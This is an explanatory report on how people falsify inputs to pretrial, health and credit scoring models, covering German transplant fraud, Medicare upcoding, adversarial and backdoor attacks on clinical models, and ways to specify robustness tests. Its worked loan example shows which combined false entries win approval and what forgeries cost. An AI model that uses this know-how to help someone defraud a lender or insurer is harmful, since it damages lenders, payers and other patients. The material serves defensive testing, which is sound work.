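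This makes some changes hard to classify. A loan officer who enters €10,000 for debts of €23,000 has made a false record, but a pretrial officer who decides that 25 hours of work counts as employment after all may have a reasonable argument, even if the score prompted the officer to look for it. A tester could at least score each record under every reading that the manual allows and count how many recommendations change.

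Officers can also leave the answers unchanged and override the recommendation. In Virginia they must justify an override in writing, and state guidelines tell them not to override more than 15% of recommendations. Some get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without recording an override. Officers' reasons for departing from the recommendation varied. One opposed release for anyone charged with rape, fearing blame if the person attacked someone else, while another thought a homeless daily heroin user was safer in jail. A third refused to override at all, believing the tool worked best as designed.

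A strict limit on overrides may therefore encourage staff to change the inputs instead, which is harder to trace. Kentucky calculates PSA scores in state-run call centres, which makes oversight easier, but Riley found that the state's officers could still influence judges through their written reports. Her interviews show that many staff knowingly change inputs or outputs, but they cannot show how often this happens or whether the changes make the scores less accurate.

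### What defendants say about themselves

Short of giving a false name, a defendant can do little to distort a Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Utah State Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) tells staff to answer the risk factors from the person's adult criminal history.

Other tools depend more on interviews. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, compared the tools in four large urban courts. All four included age, charges and criminal history. Three also included alcohol or drug use, three included education or employment, two included home and family life, and one included the defendant's attitudes. Staff could check answers about drug use against criminal records, but information about employment, family and attitudes came only from the interview. A judge in one of these courts doubted the score partly because some of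 the information came from the defendant and might be inaccurate.

COMPAS also builds its scales from a questionnaire. *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), by the tool's developer, Northpointe, explains that an agency can choose which scales to include and that the item numbers change with the choice. To find out which fields a defendant could misstate, a tester must therefore get the agency's own version and identify each question by its wording. The tester should also ask whether anyone compares the answers with official records or with each other, and what staff do about conflicts.

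These checks work better for questions about facts than for questions about attitudes. A drug conviction can contradict a denial of drug use, and an employer can confirm a job, but no record shows whether a defendant holds the attitudes they claim. Asking the same question twice in different words can catch someone who answers carelessly, but it will not catch a defendant who lies consistently.

A missing interview can also harm a defendant. Virginia's tool requires an interview, and pretrial officers in one jurisdiction told Riley they suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined, to avoid having to arrange it. Defendants reported as declining got no score. A public defender said courts hold a note about non-cooperation against the client. A robustness test that only alters answers on completed forms would miss false reports of refusal.

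### One wrong answer

In July 2017 San Francisco police arrested a man for gun possession while he was on felony probation. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017) reports that the judge followed the PSA recommendation and released him under assertive case management. Five days later, he and another suspect allegedly shot and killed a film scout. *Letter offers window into mistaken release of San Francisco Twin Peaks murder* (Lee, 2017) reports that the city's pretrial agency then wrote to the courts to admit a serious error in the assessment, and that he would have stayed in custody without the error.

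The error was in the ninth question, about earlier sentences. ABC7 News reports that the answer was "no", although the man had recently served three months in jail. It is unclear whether he gave the false answer or a staff member recorded it wrongly. The difference matters for a threat model, but in either case checking the answer against the jail's own records could have caught the error.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand and requires continuing quality checks. Automatic scoring prevents addition errors but not wrong answers to the assessment's questions. In San Francisco, the pretrial agency carried out 8,134 assessments in 2025, but the sheriff's office reviewed only 22, which it judged 98% accurate. In its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court objected that the sample was far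 too small. The court was also arguing for another agency to take over the work, but its objection to the sample size is correct.

The 98% is probably the share of answers that were correct, because no whole number of correct assessments out of 22 comes to 98%. Each form has nine answers, so about four of the 198 would be wrong. If each wrong answer was on a different form, about four of the 22 defendants had an error in their record, and the 2017 case shows that one error can be enough.

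### What judges do with the recommendation

A false entry matters only if it affects the judge's decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool scores the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and a 6 brings a recommendation to detain. Judges released 88% of defendants with a release recommendation and 54% of those with a detention recommendation. Much of that gap is due to the second group's worse records. The release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changes from release to detain. The score on the judge's report also changes from 5 to 6 there, so the drop may reflect both changes.

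If judges responded the same way to a falsified record, an official who pushed defendants just over the cutoff would cause about one in seven of them to be jailed instead of released. An error in the other direction would free a similar share.

Judges can override the recommendation, but they are a weak safeguard against false entries. In this city they generally decided from the written report before the hearing, without input from the defendant or the lawyers, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. A defendant therefore had almost no opportunity to point out a wrong entry. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. This finding concerns ordinary records, so it does not show how well judges spot false ones.

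Judges also face more scrutiny for releasing a defendant who then hurts someone than for detaining one who is not dangerous. Several of the 27 judges Esthappan interviewed dreaded news reports that a defendant they had released had hurt someone. Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city also seem to have leaned toward detention. They recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain the defendant.

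Mistaken detention is also much harder to detect afterwards. A person in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime outside, so nobody can tell from the court's data whether that person would have done either. In San Francisco, a wrong "no" led to a letter to the courts and national news coverage, but a wrong "yes" to the same question could have kept a harmless person in jail, and probably nobody would have looked at the form again.

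## Who can alter a health record used by a classifier, and what happens when they do

More people contribute to a hospital record than to a loan application or a pretrial form. During one stay, a patient describes symptoms, a nurse draws blood, a laboratory tests it, a monitor logs the heart rate, and a coder turns the doctor's notes into diagnosis and billing codes. Each of these people can change only some fields, and their interests differ. A doctor may exaggerate an illness to get a patient treated sooner, while an insurer may want the same exaggeration because it brings in more money.

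| Source of the field | Who can alter it | What a change could gain | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's statement, such as pain or alcohol use | The patient, or whoever writes down the answer | A drug, a treatment, cheaper insurance | Blood or urine tests, for some answers |
| Diagnosis or billing code | Doctor, hospital coder, insurer's staff | A larger payment | Comparison with the medical notes |
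| Laboratory value | Whoever takes, labels or tests the sample | A higher place on a waiting list | Earlier results and related tests |
| Device reading, such as blood pressure | Whoever attaches the device, sets it or copies the number | Admission, discharge or a drug | A second reading |
| Computed severity score | Anyone who can alter its inputs | Priority for treatment | Recalculation from verified inputs |

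The best-documented manipulation is of diagnosis codes and severity scores. Because fixed rules use these fields to set payments or allocate organs, people have an incentive to alter them, and auditors have reason to check for it.

### Diagnoses that raise an insurer's payment

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, which 55% of eligible members had chosen by 2025, it pays a private insurer a regular sum for each member. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, adjusts this sum with a risk score, which it calculates from the diagnoses the insurer submits and from details such as the member's age and sex. Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient's condition justifies.

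MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, shows how much one diagnosis code added to an insurer's payment in 2022. For an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, the insurer received $8,010 a year, made up of $6,726 for his age and other personal details and $1,284 for the diabetes. If the insurer also reported vascular disease, it received another $3,620, or 45% more, whether or not anyone treated him for it.

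Insurers find more codes in two main ways. They arrange health risk assessments, in which someone asks members about their conditions, often at home. They also carry out chart reviews, in which staff search existing medical records for diagnoses the doctor did not report. Arnold Ventures (2026), an American philanthropy, cites the commission's finding that these methods produce about half of the extra coding.

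The payment formula makes the extra codes more valuable than they should be. CMS fits it to the records of patients in traditional Medicare, whose doctors are paid mostly for procedures and have little reason to list every illness. When a doctor leaves out a diagnosis, the formula attributes the cost of treating it to other fields in the patient's record and gives those fields too much weight. CMS then uses the same weights to pay insurers that list far more diagnoses.

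Geruso and Layton (2020) used county-level data to compare growth in risk scores between private plans and traditional Medicare. According to MedPAC's summary, scores grew about 6% faster in the first year after people joined a private plan and about 2% faster in the second. MedPAC itself estimates the accumulated gap. It puts the risk scores of private-plan members 14% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and projects a gap of 10% for 2026. CMS cuts all private-plan scores by 5.9% to compensate, which still leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion in 2026.

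The $22 billion is not an estimate of fraud, because some of the additional diagnoses are real illnesses that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have reported. MedPAC says the available data often cannot separate fraud from more complete reporting. In one study it cites, Kronick and colleagues found that private insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. In another, Oseran and colleagues checked laboratory data and medical records and found that neither condition was more common among private-plan members. So the extra codes probably do not reflect sicker members. But the comparison does not show whether insurers are reporting obesity that is absent or doctors in traditional Medicare are failing to report obesity that is present.

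The size of the gap is also disputed. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for a group that promotes Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts it at only 1.5% to 2%. The commission assumes that people of the same age and sex, with the same eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and the same institutional status, are equally ill on average. It attributes any remaining difference to coding. If private-plan members were sicker in ways that these details miss, its estimate would be too high. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) defends the estimates as highly credible. Correa and Patil write in *The Game(ing) isn't Over* that few people dispute the direction of the finding, and even the figure Buck cites is above zero.

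CMS has responded partly by changing how the fields that insurers had used most aggressively affect the payment. It removed angina, a type of chest pain, which the most intensive fifth of private contracts had coded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. It also gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so insurers no longer gain by reporting a more serious form. The 5.9% cut is cruder because it is the same for every plan. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that coded too little to offset the cut, so those plans lost money, while eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare and kept most of the gain.

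From 2027, CMS will also ignore diagnoses that come from a chart review and aren't linked to a specific visit, except for members who change insurer (*2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2026). It expects this to lower risk scores by 1.53% on average. Commenting on the proposal, Fiedler (2026) cited published estimates that such diagnoses had raised scores by 1.8% as of 2021. He pointed out that CMS seems to have assumed in its forecast that insurers will recover only a small fraction of the lost diagnoses in other ways. An insurer that can link the same diagnosis to a visit would still be paid for it.

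### A false dialysis entry and a place on the liver waiting list

Germany has given out donor livers since 2006 mainly by a severity score called MELD, which predicts whether a patient will die within three months. It uses three blood values: bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails; the INR, which measures how slowly blood clots; and creatinine, a waste product that failing kidneys leave in the blood. With bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and any value below 1 counted as 1, the standard formula is

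MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient with failed kidneys would look healthy. The rules therefore set creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week, or continuously for 24 hours. This correction is medically sensible, but it replaces a laboratory measurement with a single yes-or-no answer.

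A patient with a bilirubin of 1.85, an INR of 1.3 and a creatinine of 1.0 has a MELD score of 12. If a doctor falsely reports dialysis, the creatinine term rises from zero to 13.3 and the score becomes 25, although the three blood values have not changed. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that the average score at transplantation in Berlin's Charité hospital rose from 15.8 to 20.1 between 2005 and 2012. The false report would have moved this patient from well below that average to well above it.

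Some German doctors gave false information about their transplant patients. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* (Hunold, Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports that auditors found serious violations at four centres after irregularities came to light in 2012. Staff had manipulated blood samples or reported dialysis that never took place. The Leipzig clinic said that 38 people had been wrongly registered as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Transplant scandal prompts German reforms* (2013). Saxony's medical chamber (Sächsische Landesärztekammer) described manipulation at Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Munich hospital Rechts der Isar as proven, though the Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that Münster rejected the accusations.

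The auditors examined transplants from 2010 and 2011 at every liver centre, in part by sampling, according to the Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission*. In 15 of the 24 centres, they found smaller breaches of the rules without any suspicion of deliberate falsification. Heilpraxisnet, citing the German Medical Association, reports that later checks found systematic manipulation and irregularities in heart transplants at clinics in five cities, where staff had again made patients look sicker than they were. The same checks found no violations in kidney transplants.

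Germany kept the MELD score and changed who controls its inputs. Deutsches Ärzteblatt (2015), the German doctors' journal, lists the main measures. Several people must now approve an entry on the waiting list, an independent office receives confidential reports, and auditors have been able to visit without notice since August 2012. Hannover's university hospital already involved at least three doctors in each transplant decision, and it said in a statement carried by idw, a science news service, that it had added another specialist under a December 2012 rule. The audits continue, but the Bundesärztekammer's report for December 2024 to November 2025 describes checks that focused on transplants from 2019 to 2021, so auditors may discover a false entry several years after the patient received the organ.

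Leipzig's hospital added a faster check in November 2012. Its laboratory, which is independent of the transplant team, began reviewing every MELD score before anyone sent it to Eurotransplant, which allocates the organs. The ordering doctor still stated whether the patient was on dialysis. Laboratory doctors then compared that answer and the blood values with earlier results and other measures of liver function. Hunold and colleagues studied 7,270 of these scores over six years and found that 193 failed the check.

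In 30 cases, the doctor had wrongly answered yes to the dialysis question. In 22 of these, the blood values did not fit a patient on dialysis, and in the other eight, the patient had received dialysis that did not meet the definition. Correcting the answer lowered the median score from 33.0 to 22.5. The laboratory confirmed 558 dialysis entries in the same period, so roughly one in 20 was wrong. Four errors were in the opposite direction and would have lowered the patient's score. Hunold and colleagues identified no deliberate misreporting, so honest mistakes alone can produce the same false entry that other doctors had used to cheat.

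The clotting value, or INR, also needs checking, because blood thinners raise it without making the liver any worse. A doctor who conceals that a patient takes them can therefore raise the score. In the example above, an INR of 2.65 instead of 1.3 would add eight points. An underfilled sample tube or a setting on the laboratory's equipment can have a similar effect. If a patient's blood does not clot at all, the reported INR depends on how long the machine waits before it stops, which each laboratory chooses. A tester who marked laboratory values as immutable because a machine produces them would miss these ways of changing the score.

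### Attacks on models that read patient records

The Medicare and MELD formulas are simple enough that a person can see how to manipulate them by reading them, but researchers have used software to attack more complicated models. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used MIMIC-III, a public database from the intensive-care units of a Boston hospital. They built 37,559 records, each with 19 vital signs and laboratory values for each of 48 hours, or 912 numbers. They trained a long short-term memory network, a neural network designed for sequences, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital.

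The attack looks for an altered record X̃, close to the original X, that minimises

max(z_old(X̃) − z_new(X̃), −κ) + λ Σ|X̃ − X|

Here z_old is the network's internal score for its original prediction and z_new its score for the opposite one. The first part shrinks as the prediction approaches a flip, and κ, usually zero, sets how decisive the flip must be. The second part penalises the total size of the changes. A larger λ makes the attack change fewer numbers, usually by a larger amount each.

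Sun and colleagues attacked only records that the network had classified correctly. For more than half of the patients it had correctly expected to survive, the attack made the network predict death by changing 27 of the 912 numbers (about 3%), none by more than 15% of its range. Changing a prediction of death to survival was harder. The attack concentrated on recent hours, and the values it exploited most were sodium and carbon dioxide in one direction and creatinine and sodium in the other.

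A 15% change can be small in practice. If sodium in the data ran from 125 to 150 millimoles per litre, say, it would be a change of less than 4, which could pass for normal variation. Some of the altered records would still look wrong to a doctor, because Sun and colleagues placed no strict constraints on the attack. For example, acidity, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide in the blood obey a chemical equation:

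pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate ÷ (0.03 × carbon dioxide))

With a bicarbonate of 24 and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40, the pH is 7.40. If an attack raises only the carbon dioxide pressure to 60, the pH should fall to 7.22, so a record that still shows 7.40 is inconsistent. The data also had an entry for each hour. Laboratories do not test blood that often, so Sun and colleagues filled in the missing values, which the attack could then alter as if they were real test results.

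This early result concerns one small network that was unreliable even without an attack. About 59% of the patients it predicted would die survived. Sun and colleagues wanted to show clinicians which measurements need extra care because a small error could change the prediction, not to study forgery. The experiment is less convincing as a model of fraud, because nobody has an obvious reason to change 27 blood values to make a patient who survived appear likely to die.

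Later researchers paid more attention to what an attacker could plausibly do. *SurvAttack* (2024) attacks survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. The attacker only needs to be able to submit records and see the model's predictions. The attack chooses its changes using a medical ontology, a structured list of related clinical terms. *TabularBench* also includes a model of intensive-care survival as a target.

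*SoK* (2024) tests poisoning on the same Boston database, again with models that predict death from the first 48 hours in intensive care. In this backdoor attack, the attacker hides a pattern in some training records so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. The pattern consists of small random changes to numbers that can vary during a stay, such as blood pressure. Sex and height stay fixed because changes to them would make the altered records less believable. The attacker must also be able to change the hospital's training data, which few people can do. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) describes eight ways this might happen and argues that privacy law can make such tampering harder to detect. These scenarios apply earlier security research to hospitals to show what might be possible, but they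 do not measure how often it would succeed.

### Why medicine might attract attackers

Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that American medicine gives people a motive and an opportunity for adversarial attacks. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises their case. Official guidelines often require insurance to cover a procedure if the patient meets certain criteria. A doctor whose patient narrowly misses one criterion could gain by altering the evidence. Experts also disagree about borderline diagnoses, which makes it hard to prove that an answer is wrong. Many published medical image models share a similar design, so an attack on one may work on others.

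Some of these reasons apply better to images than to tables. For instance, Finlayson and colleagues point out that medical images are highly standardised, so an attacker need not account for changes in lighting or position. The point about payment applies to both. *Rebirth of Distributed AI* repeats the argument that insurers will rely on deep learning to decide claims worth billions of dollars, and that many people would like to influence those decisions.

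There are probably easier ways to cheat a health insurer than attacking an algorithm, and the Medicare case supports this. An insurer can look up what a diagnosis of vascular disease is worth and report it, without using an algorithm to search for weaknesses. Falsely reporting dialysis was just as easy. The evidence therefore supports Finlayson and colleagues about the motive for manipulating records, but suggests that simpler methods are enough, at least for now. This could change as payers close the easy routes. If CMS replaced its published formula with a neural network, insurers could no longer look up the value of each code, and software that tried many combinations would become more useful to them.

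Clinicians might also notice implausible values, but Leipzig's experience supports this only in part. Between 2010 and 2012, the clinic had 38 false dialysis registrations despite all the medical staff around those patients. Once an independent laboratory became responsible for checking, it caught 22 dialysis entries because the other blood values did not fit. Medical expertise was not enough without someone whose job was to compare the values. The 22 entries were honest mistakes, and a forger could have altered the related values as well. Hunold and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory values alone cannot rule out blood thinners when the INR changes only slightly, and an attack like the one by Sun and colleagues searches for small changes. Relying on clinicians to notice also assumes that they are honest, which was not always true in the transplant cases.

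### Who is harmed

A patient may benefit when someone alters their record. In the German cases, the patient moved up the transplant waiting list, but one who was not yet so ill also faced the risks of a transplant earlier than necessary. Members of private Medicare plans may also gain, because insurers can spend part of the additional money on benefits such as eye care. But a false diagnosis can stay in the record and mislead the next doctor. It can also distort a clinical model. If a hospital trained a model on records in which many people with a code for vascular disease did not have it, the model would underestimate how dangerous the disease is, even though nobody had meant to poison it.

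The payer's loss is the easiest to count, and Medicare passes some of it on to its members through premiums. MedPAC estimates that the higher payments to private plans, including those unrelated to coding, add about $175 a year to each member's premium. If coding accounts for the same share of this increase as of the higher payments, it costs each member about $50 a year. People in traditional Medicare pay this too, but don't get the private plans' additional benefits.

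When treatment is scarce, other patients bear the harm of a falsified record. A patient with a false score of 25 may receive a liver ahead of someone with a true score of 24. Auditors can count the false entries, but they can rarely say who would otherwise have received the organ or whether that person died waiting. Hunold and colleagues write that the violations also contributed to a fall in organ donation in Germany, which would have harmed patients at honest hospitals. Robust accuracy does not measure these harms, because it counts the wrong answer about the patient who moved up the list but not the effect on the patient who moved down.

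## Specifying which changes a robustness test should allow

A threat model describes an attacker, such as an applicant who can enter any income but cannot change the credit bureau's files. The tester turns this description into rules that an attack program can check on every altered record. The tester lists the mutable features and the directions in which each can change, writes down the feature constraints, chooses how to measure the size of a change, states what the attacker knows, and sets the attack budget.

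These choices define a search problem. Given a record x that the model classifies correctly, find an altered record x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ F(x)

x′ ⊨ Φ

c(x, x′) ≤ B

F is the model's decision after it applies the threshold, so the first line requires the decision to change. Φ is the list of constraints, including a rule for each immutable feature that x′ must keep the value in x, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The function c gives the cost of turning x into x′, in a unit the tester chooses, and B is the attack budget. The model is vulnerable at x if any x′ meets all three conditions. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) states the problem in nearly the same form.

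The formula doesn't specify which wrong decisions matter. He and colleagues count any wrong prediction as a success, but a lender worried about false approvals should start only from applications that the model rightly rejected. The formula also doesn't ensure that the true answer stays the same, so the tester has to settle that when deciding which changes to allow.

### A rejected loan application

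Suppose a lender uses this logistic regression:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 3.0 × (monthly debt payments ÷ monthly income) + 0.4 × recent credit inquiries − 0.01 × months employed

The log-odds are a sum, s, which the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts into a probability. A credit inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's bureau file, usually because that person has applied for credit. The lender rejects anyone whose probability of default is 20% or more.

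An applicant pays 1,200 a month on debts, earns 3,000, has two recent inquiries and has held the same job for 12 months. The log-odds are −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.12 = −1.12, which gives a probability of 24.6%, so the lender rejects the application. A probability of 20% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8), or −1.386. The applicant therefore needs to lower the log-odds by about 0.27.

| Field | True value | Value that wins approval on its own | What the applicant can do |
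|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 3,000 | 3,856 | State any figure, unless the lender asks for proof |
| Monthly debt payments | 1,200 | 933 | Leave out a debt that the bureau does not list |
| Months employed | 12 | 39 | State any whole number, unless the lender calls the employer |
| Recent inquiries | 2 | 1 | Add one by applying elsewhere, but not remove one |
| Payments ÷ income | 0.40 | 0.311 | Nothing directly |

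With one fewer inquiry, the probability would fall to 17.9%. But the bureau keeps that count, so the applicant would have to file a false dispute or wait until an inquiry is no longer recent. The applicant could also reach 39 months honestly by staying in the job for another 27. The specification should allow a false claim of 39 months but not 27 more months of real work, because the work may make the applicant a better risk.

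An applicant can tell several smaller lies instead of one large one. Reporting an income of 3,300, payments of 1,080 and 18 months in the job brings the probability down to 19.8%. A test that changed one field at a time would miss this combination.

The last row of the table explains why constraints matter. If an attack program lowers the ratio to 0.311 and leaves everything else alone, the model approves the loan. But the record then shows payments of 1,200, an income of 3,000 and a ratio of 0.311, when 1,200 ÷ 3,000 is 0.40. The lender's software calculates the ratio itself, so nobody could submit this record. The missing constraint is

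ratio = monthly debt payments ÷ monthly income

A tester who works only with the features the model receives cannot see the contradiction, because payments and income no longer appear separately. A safer test lets the attack change the fields that people enter and then recalculates the rest. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo et al., 2023) does this for card fraud, where many of the model's features summarise a customer's transactions over time.

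A specification should forbid raising or lowering a value only when the attacker cannot make that change, not because the change looks pointless. For example, an applicant can understate income as easily as overstate it. Understating it never helps under this formula, but in a model built from boosted trees it could improve the score in some cases.

A loan officer, who can re-enter the figures and see the new rating, needs a separate specification.

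### Constraints from a bank's own system

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, divides the rules into those that set which fields can change, those that limit the type and range of a single field, and those that link fields. The invented loan needs only a few of these rules. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues wrote such rules for a system in use at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020).

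The system decides whether to let a customer overdraw an account. It approves safe requests automatically and sends the others to an employee, who can overrule it. The system had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months when the study appeared. The model is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees (500 here). It classified 80% of test requests correctly. Each request has 46 features from about a dozen sources.

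Only 16 of these features are mutable. Customers cannot change the level of risk the bank assigns them, for example, or features that summarise data over time. A changed record must still satisfy the bank's rules. The transaction must exceed the account balance, because otherwise there is no overdraft. The risk level must be a whole number within a fixed range, and the debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. A confidentiality agreement prevented Ghamizi and colleagues from naming the real features, so they give substitutes of similar complexity.

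They write every constraint in one of two forms. Either a field must take a value from a fixed list, or it must be equal to, unequal to, above or below an arithmetic expression made from numbers and other fields. The record must satisfy all of the constraints together. Some if-then rules also fit this form. To say that an unemployed person has no months of employment, for example, a tester can code "employed" as 0 or 1 and require

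months employed ≤ 600 × employed

Ghamizi and colleagues first ran three existing attacks that ignored the constraints. The attacks changed the model's decision for 17%, 75% and 80% of the requests, but none of the altered records was valid. They then adapted the attack on decision trees to leave immutable features alone and update dependent ones. The adapted attack still produced no valid record that the model misclassified.

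Their own program searches for small alterations to a record that keep it valid, change the model's decision and obtain a large overdraft. They ran it on 4,000 requests that the model had rightly rejected. Its success rate depends on how many of the bank's conditions an attack must meet to count as successful.

| What counts as a success | Share of the 4,000 requests |
|---|---|
| The model approves the altered request | 27.1% |
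| The altered record also satisfies every constraint | 17.2% |
| The overdraft also exceeds 1,000 currency units | 8.45% |

The bank cared about the last row because a fraudulent overdraft of a few euros would hardly matter to it. After Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the model on 4,000 of the altered records, the same program found no valid attack on 4,000 new requests. A different attack, or the same program with other settings, might still succeed.

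The bank's constraints are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) instead uses public records from Lending Club, an American lender, with about 915,000 loans for training and 305,000 for testing. Researchers can use these records to compare attacks on the same data, but not to determine which records another lender's software would accept.

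### Missing, loose and strict constraints

At the Luxembourg bank, missing constraints could have led a tester to overestimate or underestimate the risk. The most successful existing attack would have appeared to change 80% of decisions if the tester never checked its records, and 0% if the tester threw out the invalid ones. The constrained search later succeeded on 8.45%. The 0% is probably the more dangerous mistake, because discarding invalid records makes the test look careful.

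A constraint can also be too loose. In its successful runs, the search at the Luxembourg bank pushed the overdraft up to 100 million currency units, which Ghamizi and colleagues describe as the most the system authorised. That seems extraordinary for a customer's overdraft, and a tester who saw it should ask the bank whether the real limit was that high or the specification was wrong. If the real limit was that high, lowering it would protect the bank more cheaply than retraining the model.

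Some tools reduce the weight of doubtful records instead of excluding them. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present AURORA, a testing tool that they tried on a detector of network intrusions. It measures how far each altered record has moved and gives less weight to those beyond a threshold:

threshold = 2C + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical fields

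Here C is the number of categorical fields. Switching one category changes two columns of zeros and ones, which counts as a distance of 2, so an attack could switch every categorical field in the record and still stay within the threshold. In a loan application, this could mean a new occupation, housing status and loan purpose. The tool also never reduces a successful attack's weight to zero, even if the record is invalid. Silva and colleagues designed it this way so that the score keeps some information about every attack, but zero is the right weight for a lender whose software would refuse the record.

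Constraints that are too strict can make a robustness test miss real attacks. This can happen when a program infers them from past records, as an attack called CaFA does. It looks for denial constraints, which are rules that forbid certain combinations of values. Suppose none of the lender's past customers had both less than two years in a job and an income above 3,800. A program might infer a rule against that combination and never try an income of 3,856 with 12 months' employment. The lender's software would still accept that application, because an attacker has to satisfy only the rules the lender enforces, not every pattern in past records.

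Inferring the rules saves work and can uncover links that nobody thought to write down. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) chose its attacks partly because they came with prepared datasets and constraints, which suggests that preparing these takes a lot of effort. A reasonable compromise is to have a program propose rules and someone who knows the application software accept or reject each one.

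### Distance budgets

After setting the constraints, the tester has to decide how much change to allow, commonly by setting a maximum distance between the original and altered records. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), which treats self-reported income as open to manipulation and date of birth as fixed, limits the change in each feature to 0.05.

In the invented loan example, the income change that a budget allows depends on the lender's other customers, even if the applicant and the model stay the same. Suppose the lender has rescaled incomes that run from zero to 20,000. A budget of 0.05 then allows a change of 1,000, so the applicant can claim 3,856. If the highest income in the data were only 10,000, the same budget would allow a change of 500, and the applicant could claim at most 3,500. The probability at that income is 21.6%, so that lie alone would fail.

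Categories cause a different problem for the many attacks that use straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Switching from "renter" to "owner" changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of √2 (about 1.41), while moving income from the bottom of its scale to the top is a distance of only 1. According to *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025), this imbalance forces attacks either to severely restrict category changes or to allow disproportionately large changes elsewhere.

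Tests that count altered fields avoid the scaling problem but treat all fields alike. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant from employed to unemployed. This alters only one field, but if the new entry is true, the applicant is a higher risk and a lender would be right to reject the loan.

Distance still has some uses. Researchers can measure it without knowing what forgers charge, and they can use it to compare attacks on the same data. Keeping changes small also helped the search in Luxembourg find valid records. When Ghamizi and colleagues removed that goal, none of the altered records satisfied the constraints.

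### Costs and profits

Kireev and colleagues measure a change by its cost to the attacker instead of by distance. They add up the costs of all altered fields, so altering three fields costs more than altering only one of them. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and changes of category can also be assigned a cost.

In the invented loan example, suppose a forged payslip costs 200. If the lender asks for no proof, an applicant who earns 3,000 can claim 3,856 at no cost. If the lender asks for a payslip, the false claim costs 200. If it also telephones the employer, and a dishonest payroll clerk charges 1,000 to confirm the figure, the claim costs 1,200. The distance from 3,000 to 3,856 is the same in all three cases, but a lender would expect far fewer applicants to attempt the last one.

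An attacker also considers what success is worth. Kireev and colleagues call the difference utility:

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here g is the gain from a successful attack. An attacker who wants a profit u of at least m goes ahead only if u ≥ m. If altering the record does not change the gain, this is the same as a cost limit of g(x) − m, so each record has its own budget. Suppose approval is worth 500 to the applicant because the only other loan on offer costs that much more in interest. Paying 200 for a fake payslip leaves a profit of 300, while paying 1,200 leaves a loss of 700.

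These ideas were tested on three public datasets. The last two columns of the table compare a normal model with one that does not use any field the attacker could change.

| Dataset | Records | What the attacker can change | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy without the changeable fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 3,400 accounts | Likes, retweets and similar activity, by buying them | 77.5% | 77.3% |
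| IEEECIS | About 600,000 card and online payments | Card type, email domain, device type | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit | About 300,000 home-loan applications | 28 of the 33 fields used | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Removing the changeable fields barely reduces the bot detector's performance, but it leaves the loan model doing little better than guessing.

Kireev and colleagues estimated the price of each change. In the payment data, a different device type costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a new card $20. The card estimate is based on prices in online criminal markets. For home loans, a new phone number costs $10, a temporary transfer of a car to the applicant $100, a false diploma $1,000 and each extra dollar of income $1.

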